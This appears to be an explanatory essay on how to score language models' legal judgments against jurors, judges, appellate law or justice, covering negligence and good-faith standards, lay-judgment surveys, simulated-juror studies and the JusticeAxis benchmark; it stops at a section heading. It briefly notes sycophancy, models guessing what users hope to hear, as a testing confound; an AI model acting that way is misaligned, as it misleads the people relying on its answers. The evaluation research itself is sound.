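# Human verdicts or correct answers: how to test a machine's legal judgment

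## Legal standards, who applies them, and four ways to score a machine

Much of the law depends on whether somebody behaved reasonably, honestly or fairly. When a driver hits a cyclist or a company exploits a gap in a contract, a judge or jury has to decide whether the conduct fell short of what the law requires. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read a page of facts and produce a verdict with reasons. Some judges are taking an interest. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) quotes Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, who wrote in 2024 that he had at first thought it ludicrous to use such models to interpret legal texts but had since come round to "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

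Scoring a machine's legal answers requires an answer key. The American Constitution settles whether a 34-year-old may become President, but nobody can look up whether a particular shop took reasonable care on a particular afternoon. For a question like that, a tester might use the verdicts of jurors, the rulings of judges, the law as higher courts state it, or an ideal of justice. The same answer can be right by one of these measures and wrong by another, because of the kind of legal norm involved and the way courts divide the work of applying it.

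### Rules and standards

Legal theorists divide legal norms into rules and standards. A rule has conditions that lawmakers fix in advance, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour or a requirement that sellers of poison label the bottle. Once a court knows how fast a car was going, it has almost nothing left to decide. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves its application to judgment in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out beforehand what they may do and for the courts that judge them later. Rules also give the wrong result in some cases. A limit of 45 penalizes a careful driver doing 50 on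 an empty road but not a careless one doing 40 in fog.

The best-known standard is reasonable care, which comes from negligence, the branch of law under which a person who carelessly injures another must pay compensation. It does not require perfection. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a chapter of an American teaching text, explains that people who had to pay for every harm they caused might give up many worthwhile activities that carry some risk. Patel and colleagues illustrate the standard with a spill in a grocery store. No statute sets a time limit, such as three minutes, for cleaning it up. The store must take reasonable care in the circumstances, and somebody has to decide what that required in the particular case.

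One way to decide what is reasonable is to find out how long stores usually take. Another is to ask how long they ought to take, which may be less time than any store usually takes. Scholars have long argued over which of these "reasonable" refers to, and Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, sorts them into a descriptive camp, a prescriptive camp and a third that combines the two. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, but that common prudence is strictly "never its measure". Ordinary people seem to mix the two. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked more than two hundred people about thirteen quantities, such as the number of weeks by which a building project overruns. Patel and colleagues, who reuse his questions, report that the "reasonable" figure fell between the figure people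 thought average and the one they thought ideal. The word has a more technical sense in antitrust law, the law against monopolies and cartels, where an "unreasonable" restraint of trade need not be one that ordinary citizens would object to.

### Judge, jury and appellate court

In common-law countries such as the United States, whose law descends from England's, judges and juries share the job of applying a legal standard. At a jury trial, the judge states the law, and the jury finds the facts and applies the standard to them to reach a verdict. If the losing side appeals, the appellate court checks whether the judge got the law right and whether a reasonable jury could have reached that verdict on that evidence. It does not hear the witnesses again.

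*Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001), a California Supreme Court decision, is a real case similar to the grocery spill. Richard Ortega slipped on a puddle of milk in a Kmart and tore ligaments in his knee. To win, he had to show that the store knew of the puddle, or would have known of it if it had taken ordinary care, in time to clean it up. Lawyers call the second kind of knowledge constructive notice. Ortega could not say how long the milk had been there. The store's former manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes, but admitted that the milk might have been there for two hours. The jury found for Ortega and awarded him $47,200.

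Kmart's appeal raised the legal question of whether a jury may infer, from the lack of a recent inspection, that a spill was there long enough for the store to have found it. The court held that it may. It left the jury to decide how long is too long, since "the cases do not impose exact time limitations", and affirmed the judgment. In a footnote, the court distinguished an inference, which a jury may draw or not, from a presumption, which the law requires it to make. So, on the court's reasoning, a jury that heard the same evidence and found for Kmart would also have been within its rights. The permissible range is the set of verdicts that a higher court would leave standing on the same facts, and in *Ortega* it appears to have included verdicts for either side.

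The California Supreme Court had already said in 1960 that the question is ordinarily one for the jury, collecting cases about a spool of thread, a banana and a pool of syrup, with inspection gaps from about 12 minutes to half an hour or more. The Fresno County Superior Court was still quoting *Ortega* for the same point in 2025. The *Ortega* court acknowledged decisions from Florida and Georgia that would not let a shopper win on missing inspections alone, so the permissible range for the same puddle can vary by state.

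The range also has a limit. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, the jury decides whether conduct lacked reasonable care if reasonable minds can differ, and the judge decides if they cannot (Steenson, 2023). The Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, dealt with a case where they could not, under California law. Bee, a Walmart shopper, did not know how long liquid had been on the floor or where it had come from. The court concluded that she had shown no genuine dispute about notice, so only one outcome was open.

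Occasionally a court goes further and turns part of a standard into a rule for everyone. The United States Supreme Court did so in a 1920s railway-crossing case, reprinted by Open Casebook. The Court conceded that juries generally decide what due care requires, but held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. It reasoned that a clear standard "should be laid down once for all by the Courts". The Court retreated from that requirement within a decade.

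In many countries, the judge who states the law also finds the facts and applies the standard. Germany and the Netherlands try negligence claims before professional judges, and England now uses civil juries in only a few kinds of case. Below, "verdict" also covers these judges' decisions.

### Good faith in contract

A second standard, good faith, governs how people carry out their contracts. Contracts leave gaps because nobody foresees everything, and the gaps give each side some discretion. A buyer who may reject goods that do not "satisfy" him might reject sound ones because the market price has fallen. American law therefore imposes a duty of good faith. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 1-304*, part of the state's version of a model commercial code, applies the duty to the performance and enforcement of every contract the code covers. The code defines good faith as honesty together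 with "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", so this standard also depends on reasonableness. English contract law has no general principle of good faith, though the legal systems of continental Europe do.

Half a century after American law adopted the duty of good faith, Feinman, in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations*, still finds "great controversy and confusion" about it. Part of the trouble is that judges describe the duty in lofty terms but make a breach hard to prove, which is the subject of MacMahon (2015), in *Good Faith and Fair Dealing as an Underenforced Legal Norm*. Some judges require a bad motive or trickery. Others defer to the defendant's business decisions or, in employment cases, decline to apply the duty at all.

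MacMahon explains this by separating two things a legal norm can do. As a conduct rule, it guides the parties, who must treat each other reasonably whenever the contract gives them discretion. As a decision rule, it guides courts, which enforce only part of that duty because they are poorly placed to second-guess commercial conduct. (These "rules" are not rules in Kaplow's sense, since both can be quite vague.) On this account, a company can breach its duty of good faith and still properly win in court. "Did the company act in good faith?" and "Would a court hold the company liable?" can therefore have different correct answers, so a benchmark's designers have to make clear which question they are asking.

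### Four tests

The simplest way to mark a machine's legal answers is an agreement score. The tester collects cases, assigns each a reference answer, which is treated as correct, and calculates the share of cases in which the machine gives that answer. A machine that matches the reference answer in 160 of 200 cases scores 80 per cent. The difficulty lies in choosing the reference answers, which can come from four sources.

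The jury test takes its reference answers from jurors, or from ordinary people standing in for them, and scores a machine by how closely its decisions match theirs. In a study of this type, Patel and colleagues asked 26 models 25 questions about legally reasonable quantities, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They put the questions to each model twenty times and compared the answers with those of 500 people recruited online, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one. Since the questions have no single correct number, they compared the full spread of human answers with that of machine answers and set legal correctness aside. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which takes up similar questions for contracts, found much more disagreement among people than among models, which a single reference answer per case would hide.

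The judge test takes its reference answers from judges who have ruled on the same case. Like the jury test, it compares a machine with human decisions, but judges have legal training and usually give reasons.

Under the appellate test, the machine must get the law right as the higher courts state it, including how far those courts defer to lower courts' verdicts. Any verdict within the permissible range counts as correct, so some cases have two right answers and an ordinary agreement score is unsuitable.

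The justice test scores a machine against the outcome that is in fact fair to the parties, whether or not anyone has reached it. No archive holds these answers, so the tester has to argue for each one, and other people may reject the argument.

### One spill, two names

The tests can give different results on the same case. In an invented example, a shopper slips on a spill in a grocery store. The spill had been there for 25 minutes, and the store inspects its floors once an hour. A researcher puts the case to 100 mock juries, groups of volunteers who hear a case and deliberate without any legal effect, and 70 of them find the store negligent. The researcher then changes only the shopper's name, to a foreign one, and 55 juries in 100 find the store negligent. An appellate court would leave either verdict standing, whichever name the shopper has. Lawyers would treat the name as a legally irrelevant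 fact, one that the law forbids the decision-maker to count. Because the numbers are invented, the size of the drop is not evidence of how prejudiced real juries are.

If the tester compares shares of answers, a machine that passes the jury test should find the store negligent about 70 times in a hundred when asked about the first shopper and about 55 times in a hundred when asked about the second. A machine that found negligence 70 times under both names would score worse on the second. If the tester instead used the majority verdict as the reference answer, "negligent" would be correct in both versions, and the agreement score would not show the effect of the name, although 15 fewer juries in every hundred sided with the second shopper.

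The example includes no figures for judges. The researcher would have to put both versions to a group of judges and score the machine against their rulings. The machine would have to match those rulings even if the judges ruled for the shopper less often under the foreign name.

The appellate test is more lenient about the verdict and stricter about the law. It accepts both "negligent" and "not negligent", since both are within the permissible range. The machine would fail if it held that 25 minutes is always too long or that hourly inspections are always enough, because courts set no exact limits and leave that question to the jury. It would also fail if it left out the requirement that the shopper show notice, or if it gave her name as a reason. But a machine whose verdicts changed with the shopper's name would pass every time if its stated reasons never mentioned the name, because the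 tester marks each answer separately and either verdict is within the range.

For the justice test, somebody has to decide whether this store owed its customers more than an hourly check of the floor. Whatever they decide, the machine should presumably give both shoppers the same answer, since a shopper's name changes nothing about the floor or the fall. It is harder to say whether the drop from 70 to 55 is also an error in the juries' verdicts, since a higher court would let each of them stand.

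## The case for testing machines against jurors

A defender of the jury test can answer that the juries made no error because reasonable care is whatever juries treat as reasonable care. On this view, the juries applied that standard to both shoppers, and a machine that treated the shoppers equally would be applying a different one. The different standard might be fairer, but no court or legislature has adopted it.

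The argument goes like this:

1. Lawmakers and courts say little about how much care is reasonable, beyond telling people to ask what an ordinary careful person would do.
2. In most disputed cases, a jury has the last word on how that applies to the facts.
3. Judges and lawyers have long known that jurors bring popular prejudice into their verdicts, and they have kept juries anyway.
4. So what juries find, prejudice included, is what the standard requires, and a machine that departs from it applies a different standard.

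The conclusion is a constitutive view of verdicts, in which juries' findings make the standard what it is. The objection that prejudice is bad does not refute this view, because a defender can agree and add that plenty of existing law is bad too. A tester of a machine's English does not mark it down for writing "went" instead of the more regular "goed", because English is whatever its speakers use. If reasonable care works the same way, the tester's job is to find out what juries do and compare the machine's answers with that.

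### What jurors hear about reasonable care

Jurors get little help in deciding how much care is enough, a point made by several legal scholars quoted in Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021). Mark Geistfeld calls negligence the leading example of a legal norm "largely determined by folk law", meaning jurors' own understanding of what people owe one another. Kenneth Abraham writes that a negligence case ultimately depends on the decision-maker's "own general normative sense of the situation". Arbel recounts that the reasonable person first appeared in an English case of 1837 as "a man of ordinary prudence", and the legal scholar Robert Rabin has argued that judges originally tied fault to what the community expected of people.

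Judges have added some content, though. In *Ortega*, the shopper had to show that the store had notice of the milk, whatever the jurors thought of its inspections. Common practice does not settle whether conduct was reasonable either. US Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in a 1903 railway case that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence". A juror who excused the railway just because every railway did the same would be misapplying the law.

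Holmes's sentence still leaves open how much prudence is reasonable. Many legal economists would answer with arithmetic. On a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

If a $50 handrail would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 injury, then *P* × *L* is $100 and leaving out the handrail is negligent, but it would not be if the handrail cost $150. The formula would make reasonable care much more specific, but only if jurors used it. Jaeger argues that even a partly economic standard would require substantial changes to tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs.

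It is roughly true that courts say little about how much care is reasonable, but they do address many related questions, such as who must prove notice and how much weight to give common practice.

### Cases that never reach a jury

State constitutions often guarantee the jury's role in applying the negligence standard, according to Patrick Kelley and Laurel Wendt, whom Jaeger quotes. But judges can keep a case from the jury, as they did with Bee's suit against Walmart.

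*Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a contract case, shows how much depends on the judge's decision. A Pepsi television advertisement offered prizes for points, including a fighter jet worth $23 million, and a viewer tried to claim the jet. Judge Kimba Wood ended the case without a jury because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the advertisement for an offer. Arbel asks how she could have known, given that Pepsi was advertising to teenagers. Judges have since ended cases the same way over a soft drink with "diet" in its name and batteries advertised as lasting "up to 50%" longer. A federal appeals court conceded in 2019 that federal judges "are not necessarily good proxies" for the unsophisticated consumers whom debt-collection law protects.

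A defender of the jury can reply that Judge Wood was still deferring to jurors, since she asked what reasonable people could think. On that view, the jury remains the measure even where no jury sits. But judges ask what a *reasonable* jury could find, and they overturn verdicts that no reasonable jury could have reached, so the courts accept that some juries get the standard wrong. Juries have the last word only within the range of verdicts a reasonable jury could reach, so the four-step argument can apply only to cases inside that range.

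Most disputes never reach a verdict, many because the parties settle, and those that go to trial are unlikely to be typical. Arbel describes jury trials as "episodic, selective, strategically framed, and usually absent". A tester who took reference answers from real verdicts would be scoring machines on an unusual sample of disputes, each presented by lawyers trying to win.

### Popular prejudice and the juror's oath

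American Heritage quotes Holmes as saying that juries serve "to let a little popular prejudice into the administration of law". In his 1899 essay *Law in Science and Science in Law*, he argued that jurors were no freer from prejudice than judges and that their prejudice was a serious defect. He still gave it as a reason for letting them decide negligence cases, because it kept the law in line with the community's feelings.

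American Heritage points out that jurors can also reflect their community's mercy when they decide unclear questions such as intent or negligence. Jurors sometimes acquit or excuse someone despite the evidence and the law, a practice known as jury nullification. People tend to praise or deplore it depending on whether they like the result. A machine that always followed the judge's instructions would lose jurors' mercy as well as their prejudice.

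However, Holmes adds in the American Heritage quotation that jurors let prejudice into their verdicts "in violation of their oath". They swear to decide on the evidence and on the law as the judge explains it. If prejudice were part of the standard, a juror who held the grocery shopper's foreign name against her would be keeping the oath, and a judge who told the jury to ignore her name would be misstating the law. Holmes seems to have believed neither. He welcomed some of the effects of jurors' prejudice but still regarded it as a breach of their oath.

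People also have reasons for keeping juries that have nothing to do with prejudice. Arbel lists several reasons for the law to consider what ordinary people think. They may find the law more legitimate if they can understand it, and they know things about daily life that officials do not. He also cites Jason Solomon, who writes that Americans historically justified the civil jury as a check on the abuse of government power. Someone who keeps juries for these reasons may tolerate jurors' prejudice without approving of it.

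The history therefore shows that courts tolerate some prejudice in verdicts. The four-step argument depends on the stronger claim that tolerated prejudice becomes part of the standard, and legal philosophers disagree about whether a verdict that stands can still be mistaken.

### Surveys and juries

Because real verdicts are so selective, testers usually use ordinary people as stand-ins for jurors. Patel and colleagues justified this in an earlier version of their study, writing that reasonableness typically has no connection to any ground truth, so comparing machines with humans "is the best way to measure AI performance".

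Even if that is right, it matters which humans are asked and in what conditions. Their respondents took an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds to answer 25 questions and a short questionnaire about themselves, which leaves at most about 16 seconds a question. Each question was a single line, such as what percentage of its profits a car manufacturer should spend on additional safety features. Respondents saw no evidence and never spoke to one another. When jurors are selected, the court can exclude people with an obvious stake or bias. Jurors then hear witnesses under cross-examination, receive the judge's instructions on the law, and argue about the case together before they answer. A survey of individuals measures lay opinion before any of these steps, each of which could change the result.

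A single jury has the opposite weakness. It goes through the whole procedure, but it is a very small sample of the community. Suppose that 60 per cent of a town's residents would call the grocery store careless. If a court draws twelve of them at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that most will think the store careless and about a one-in-six chance that most will think it careful. Otherwise they start out evenly split. Deliberation may then push them either way. So a machine that disagrees with one jury may well agree with most of the town.

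The reference answers that best fit the argument would therefore come from many mock juries that hear the same case, receive instructions and deliberate, as in the grocery example. Arbel cites industry estimates that run from a few thousand dollars for a minimal mock trial to more than $50,000 for a full one. At those rates, 100 mock juries for one spill would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, and a benchmark needs many cases. Surveys are much cheaper, which is probably the main reason most evidence on lay judgment comes from them.

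### What ordinary people count as reasonable

Surveys have nevertheless found some structure in lay judgment. Tobia's respondents put the reasonable amount between the average and the ideal, and he concluded that reasonableness is "partly statistical and partly prescriptive". If he is right, a machine that reported only what people usually do, or only what they ideally should do, would fail the jury test.

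Jaeger asked which facts affect people's judgments of negligence. Scholars had long disagreed about whether a reasonable person follows the community's practices or takes whatever precautions are worth their cost, and he thought it odd that hardly anyone had asked the people who sit on juries. In one experiment, 99 participants read four accident stories in which somebody had failed to take a precaution. He varied whether 90 per cent or 10 per cent of people took the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. Participants said whether the person had been negligent and how confident they were, and he combined the two answers into a 21-point scale.

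Common practice made a large difference to the average score, which was 15.3 when 90 per cent of people took the precaution and 10.3 when 10 per cent did. The score was only 1.1 points higher when the precaution was worth its cost than when it wasn't, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

Jaeger concluded from this and three further experiments that lay judgments of reasonableness consistently depend on what other people do and never on whether a precaution is worth its cost. The conclusion about cost is stronger than this experiment supports. Arbel calculates that the data are compatible with a true cost effect anywhere from slightly below zero to about 2.6 points, so people may care a little about cost. The finding that they care more about what other people do is much more secure. It also fits earlier work by the economist Kip Viscusi, in which people judging hypothetical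 injury cases often punished companies for weighing the costs and benefits of safety.

Jaeger later ran experiments to test whether people have in mind what others actually do or something more aspirational. Both played a part, and he suspects the balance depends on the kind of carelessness.

Even apart from juror prejudice, these findings put the jury test at odds with legal textbooks, which treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable and give cost a great deal of weight. Jaeger's participants gave most of the weight to common practice and little, if any, to cost. He sides with them in part, arguing that reasonableness is and should be partly a matter of how people behave. He also reports that such views have become less fashionable among scholars. Two of the critics, Alan Miller and Ronen Perry, say that no judge or juror can learn what the reasonable person is like from familiarity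 with their society.

### Simulated jurors

Arbel's study is the fullest attempt so far to test whether machines share these lay judgments. He first had to deal with two ways a model could pass without sharing them. A model asked about the Pepsi jet was probably trained on the court's decision and several commentaries on it, so a good answer may be recall. A newly invented case avoids that problem, but models also tend to guess what a user hopes to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Two versions of a story side by side make the point of the question easy to guess.

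Arbel's solution was to treat every session with a model as a separate participant in a randomized trial, which he could do because sessions started through a programming interface have no memory of earlier ones. He told one session that 90 per cent of people take a precaution and another that 10 per cent do. He then checked whether the models' average ratings moved in the same direction as people's ratings did in the original experiment. He ran each experiment twice, once with the model answering in its ordinary voice and once with it playing a character, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education who leans Democrat.

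He repeated three published experiments in this way, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions from models including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. One experiment was Jaeger's. Another was by Roseanna Sommers, who studied what people think consent requires. In her story, a customer buys something mainly to collect reward points for a trip. In one version, the clerk lies about what the product is, claiming that a camera is a bicycle. In the other, he describes the product truthfully but lies about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but also thought the customer had consented more when told that lie. This conflicts with legal doctrine, under which a lie that matters more should do more to undo consent.

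The table gives the change in average ratings between the two versions of each story, with the models playing characters.

| Change in the story | What participants rated | Change among people | Change among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare | Negligence (21 points) | +5.0 | +9.7 |
| Precaution worth its cost instead of not | Negligence (21 points) | +1.1 | +4.4 |
| Lie about the points instead of the product | How much the lie mattered (7 points) | +0.9 | +1.4 |
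| Lie about the points instead of the product | Consent (7 points) | +1.0 | +0.4 |

The direction matches in every row. In Jaeger's experiment, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave more weight to common practice than to cost. For consent, seven of the eight models reproduced the odd pattern Sommers found. Arbel concludes that the models learned from how ordinary people talk about carelessness and consent, because a model repeating textbooks would have reversed both patterns.

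The effect sizes match much less well. People gave common practice about four and a half times the weight they gave cost, while the models gave it a little over twice as much. Without characters to play, the models gave the two factors nearly equal weight, at 8.5 points against 6.8, which puts them closer to the economists' view than Arbel's headline result suggests. Arbel suggests that the models may have absorbed the doctrine that cost matters, or that people may care about cost to a degree that Jaeger's experiment was too small to detect. Repeating the experiment with more people would help decide between these explanations.

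Matching the direction in which people's ratings shift is also a fairly lenient test. Jaeger's score combines a verdict with the participant's confidence in it, so a machine whose ratings shift twice as far as people's could reach different verdicts in close cases. Arbel accepts this limitation, saying his simulated people are better at showing "what tends to matter" than how much it matters.

The models may also have reproduced the results from memory, since all three experiments had appeared in law journals by 2021. Keeping sessions separate stops a model from comparing its answers, but it doesn't remove published articles from the training data. Arbel concedes that he cannot completely rule out leakage. A test on unpublished experiments would be more convincing.

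Arbel used the third experiment, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, to test whether the models' judgments were closer to those of ordinary people or of people with legal training. The experiment had given both groups a story in which a consumer is told that there is no fee, then finds a $2.99 charge on every payment, which the fine print allows. People rated the charge low on fairness, higher on consent and highest on whether a court would enforce it. All eight models' ratings followed the same order. Five models came closer to the ordinary people, but with so few models, that split could easily be chance.

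Patel and colleagues compared the answers themselves and found larger gaps. The distribution of the models' answers differed detectably from the human distribution on 23 of the 25 questions, although the difference was very large on only four. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the median model answer was 90 days. For a contract that bars a former employee from working for competitors, the median length was 6 months among people and 12 among models. People thought a car manufacturer should spend 15 per cent of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5 per cent. Patel and colleagues think the models lean towards governments and perhaps towards companies.

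The jury test counts all of these gaps as errors by the machine, but on two of the questions the models may have been repeating a statute while the respondents gave their own opinions. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove somebody after a final order. California law presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable, and nearly all the models answered 24 hours to the question about landlords. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that a model could simply look up answers to their questions, but if the models did repeat the statutes here, the jury test counted knowledge of the law as an error.

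None of these experiments varied the race, sex or name of a party. Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, but this concerns whose opinions the models' answers resemble, not how the models treat the people they judge. A tester who accepted the four-step argument in full would have to give the machine the grocery case under both names and reward it for copying the juries' harsher treatment of the second shopper. Most people would find this the hardest part of the argument to accept, and the existing tests of lay agreement leave it out.

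### A dictionary of reasonableness

Arbel proposes that judges consult simulated people much as they consult dictionaries for the ordinary meaning of a word. He does not claim that lay judgment settles what the law requires, and judges would remain free to depart from the result. Judge Wood could have asked how models playing teenagers understood the Pepsi advertisement. If most of them had taken it seriously, she could still have ruled for Pepsi, but she would have had to defend the ruling as a choice about what contract law should protect rather than as a fact about what people think. Arbel wants courts to disclose the model, the prompt and the characters they used, so that both sides can challenge them.

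Arbel thinks the weight the dictionary deserves depends on the legal question. Whether a label would mislead ordinary shoppers is largely a question about what shoppers believe, so lay answers come close to settling it. Constitutional tests of reasonableness often protect people against the majority, so lay answers there mainly show when a judge departs from lay opinion. He puts negligence between the two, because it concerns both what people do and what they ought to do. This position is weaker than the four-step argument, under which lay judgment would settle negligence as well.

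A dictionary also goes out of date. When the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was about 25 years old. Public opinion can also change after a model is trained or a benchmark's verdicts are collected, leaving either one out of date. A tester who wants to measure the community's current judgment has to keep collecting new judgments from its members.

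The two positions also differ on what a judge could do in the grocery case. If she consulted Arbel's dictionary and found that negligence findings dropped from 70 in 100 to 55 in 100 when the shopper had a foreign name, she could decline to follow it and give the name as her reason. On the four-step argument, she could not give that reason, because the drop would be part of the standard she had to apply.

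## The case for testing machines against judges

A judge who declined to follow the jurors would normally have to explain why. Jurors usually announce a verdict without reasons, so when a jury finds against the second shopper, nobody can tell whether it disbelieved her or disliked her name. The losing side can examine a judge's reasons for mistakes, and a higher court can correct any it finds. Judges have also studied the law, and most have applied the same standard to many sets of facts, while a typical juror has never decided a case.

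In the many countries where judges sit alone, there are no jury verdicts to use as reference answers. Britain keeps juries for serious crimes but sends employment disputes to tribunals that sit without them. These tribunals regularly apply standards. For example, whether a dismissal was unfair depends largely on whether the employer acted reasonably. The tribunals also publish their decisions. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) worked with 13,253 of them, covering 33,158 claims, in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Mock juries would cost far too much to supply reference answers on that scale.

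### Law as a prediction of what courts will do

A theory of law also supports the judge test. Holmes, whose remark about popular prejudice supported the jury test, defined the law in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as a prediction of what courts will do. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues cite this definition in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026). Holmes was thinking of a client who only wants to know what will get him into trouble. When a lawyer tells a store that hourly inspections are too few, the store learns that a court would probably make it pay. If that is all "the law" means, a machine that predicted every ruling correctly would know all the law, and the judge test would measure the right thing.

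The theory works less well for the judge herself. Suppose she is deciding the grocery case without a jury and asks whether hourly inspections were enough. If the law is a prediction of what the court will do, she has to predict her own ruling. Either prediction, "negligent" or "not negligent", will come true if she rules that way, so neither gives her a reason to choose it. She could try to predict the appellate court instead, but that court would probably let either ruling stand, and judges on the highest court have no court above them to predict.

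A machine in her place would avoid the circularity because it would be predicting other judges' decisions. But those judges must have decided on some basis other than prediction, and the machine would copy their conclusions, including any mistaken ones, without necessarily using that basis. If machines came to decide most cases, later machines would learn from earlier machines' predictions. Holmes's theory therefore supports the judge test best when the machine advises people about courts, and much less when it decides cases itself.

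### Legal judgment prediction

Computer scientists have built a research field, legal judgment prediction, around the task Holmes described. According to *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), a system receives the facts and claims of a case and predicts the court's final order. The court's recorded outcome is the reference answer. In *VERDICT*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) ask a system to predict the relevant articles of the criminal law, the charge and the prison term, sorted into eleven ranges, for Chinese criminal cases. Their system stores its own worked cases as examples of correct practice only when its outcome matches the court's.

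The facts in such datasets usually come from the judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding the case. A judge who has ruled against a worker may write that he "failed to establish" something, and a program can learn to spot the phrase without learning any employment law. Watson and colleagues measured this problem in the British tribunal decisions. They used short summaries of the facts by a language model instructed to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two expert annotators thought the summary revealed the outcome in 289 of 1,128 test claims. A simple program trained on just 200 suspicious three-word phrases, such as "respondents failed to", predicted outcomes better than human experts who read the same summaries.

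When Watson and colleagues removed those phrases before training, performance hardly fell. They conclude that the judgments still contain useful information about how claims turn out. That is plausible, but other giveaways may have remained. A language model picked the 200 phrases, and in a check on 30 phrases its classifications agreed with a law professor's only 53 per cent of the time.

Lera and colleagues avoided the problem by using only documents filed before a case ended. They built a system from 102,721 American civil cases to forecast whether the plaintiff will win, lose or settle, and 61 per cent of its forecasts were correct. Always guessing that the plaintiff would lose would have been right in about 44 per cent of the cases. When the system gave a win or a loss more than a 90 per cent chance, at least 95 per cent of its forecasts were correct.

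Many of the outcomes in their data also don't come from a judge applying a legal standard. About a third of the cases settled, and the losses include dismissals on procedural grounds. The judge test also has the same selection problem as real jury verdicts, although it has far more cases to draw on. In a well-known economic model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, disputes go to trial when the two sides disagree about who is likely to win, which is most common when the case is close.

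### JusticeAxis

An ordinary agreement score does not distinguish a machine that follows the statute too mechanically from one that invents its own grounds for a decision. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does. It contains 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, all with publicly released recordings or footage. The machine receives audio, images and written evidence, along with candidate statutes and comparable precedents, and must produce a charge, a disposition (the kind of outcome, such as prison or probation), a sentence and its reasons.

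Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. The first is the judgment the court recorded. The second is rigid, applying the matching statute to the facts whatever the circumstances. The third is ungrounded, arguing from the story on legal grounds that the case does not support. Tu and colleagues then calculate how far the machine's outcome is from each of the three:

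distance = *a* × (1 if the dispositions differ, 0 if they match) + *b* × |log(1 + *s*) − log(1 + *t*)| ÷ log(1 + *m*)

The two sentences are *s* and *t*, the longest sentence in the data is *m*, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. Because of the logarithms, the difference between one year and two counts for more than the difference between 20 years and 21. If the machine's outcome is closest to the recorded judgment, it counts as a hit. If it is closest to one of the other two, it is a miss in that direction. A polarity score then sums up the misses:

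polarity = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) ÷ all misses

Polarity ranges from −1, when all of a machine's misses are ungrounded, to +1, when all are rigid. Tu and colleagues tested the models on 128 of the cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closest to the recorded judgment in 120 of them, or 93.75 per cent. Seven of its eight misses were rigid and one was ungrounded, so its polarity was (7 − 1) ÷ 8, or 0.75. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of cases.

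| Model | Closest to recorded judgment | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

The first four are commercial models, and their misses all leaned towards the rigid side. Misses by the other three, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and run, leaned towards the ungrounded side. The commercial models' scores are based on small numbers. GPT-5.6's polarity depends on eight cases, and Gemini's is too close to zero to show a lean either way.

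JusticeAxis treats the recorded judgment as sound by design. Suppose a court sent a first-time thief to prison for the full term in the statute and ignored that she had stolen food for her children. A machine that gave her probation would score a miss, and the benchmark would have to label it rigid or ungrounded, since it has no category for a machine that was right when the court was wrong. Because the court's own judgment was rigid, a rigid machine would give nearly the same sentence and could score a hit.

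The distance depends only on outcomes. Tu and colleagues chose this so that a machine would get no credit for fluent writing, but a machine can also score a hit with bad reasons. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* criticises existing benchmarks in general for the same problem, since they score the final order and ignore whether the machine dealt correctly with the issues leading to it.

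GPT-5.6 gave exactly the sentence that the court recorded in 85 per cent of cases, which also needs some explanation because criminal courts usually have a good deal of discretion over sentences. Some outcomes may have been easy to match, such as acquittals or fixed terms. The model may also have recognised some of the cases, since they were public. Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes, which would make recognition harder without ruling it out. A test on cases decided after the models' training would help to show how much recognition contributed.

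### An experiment on judges, students and GPT-4o

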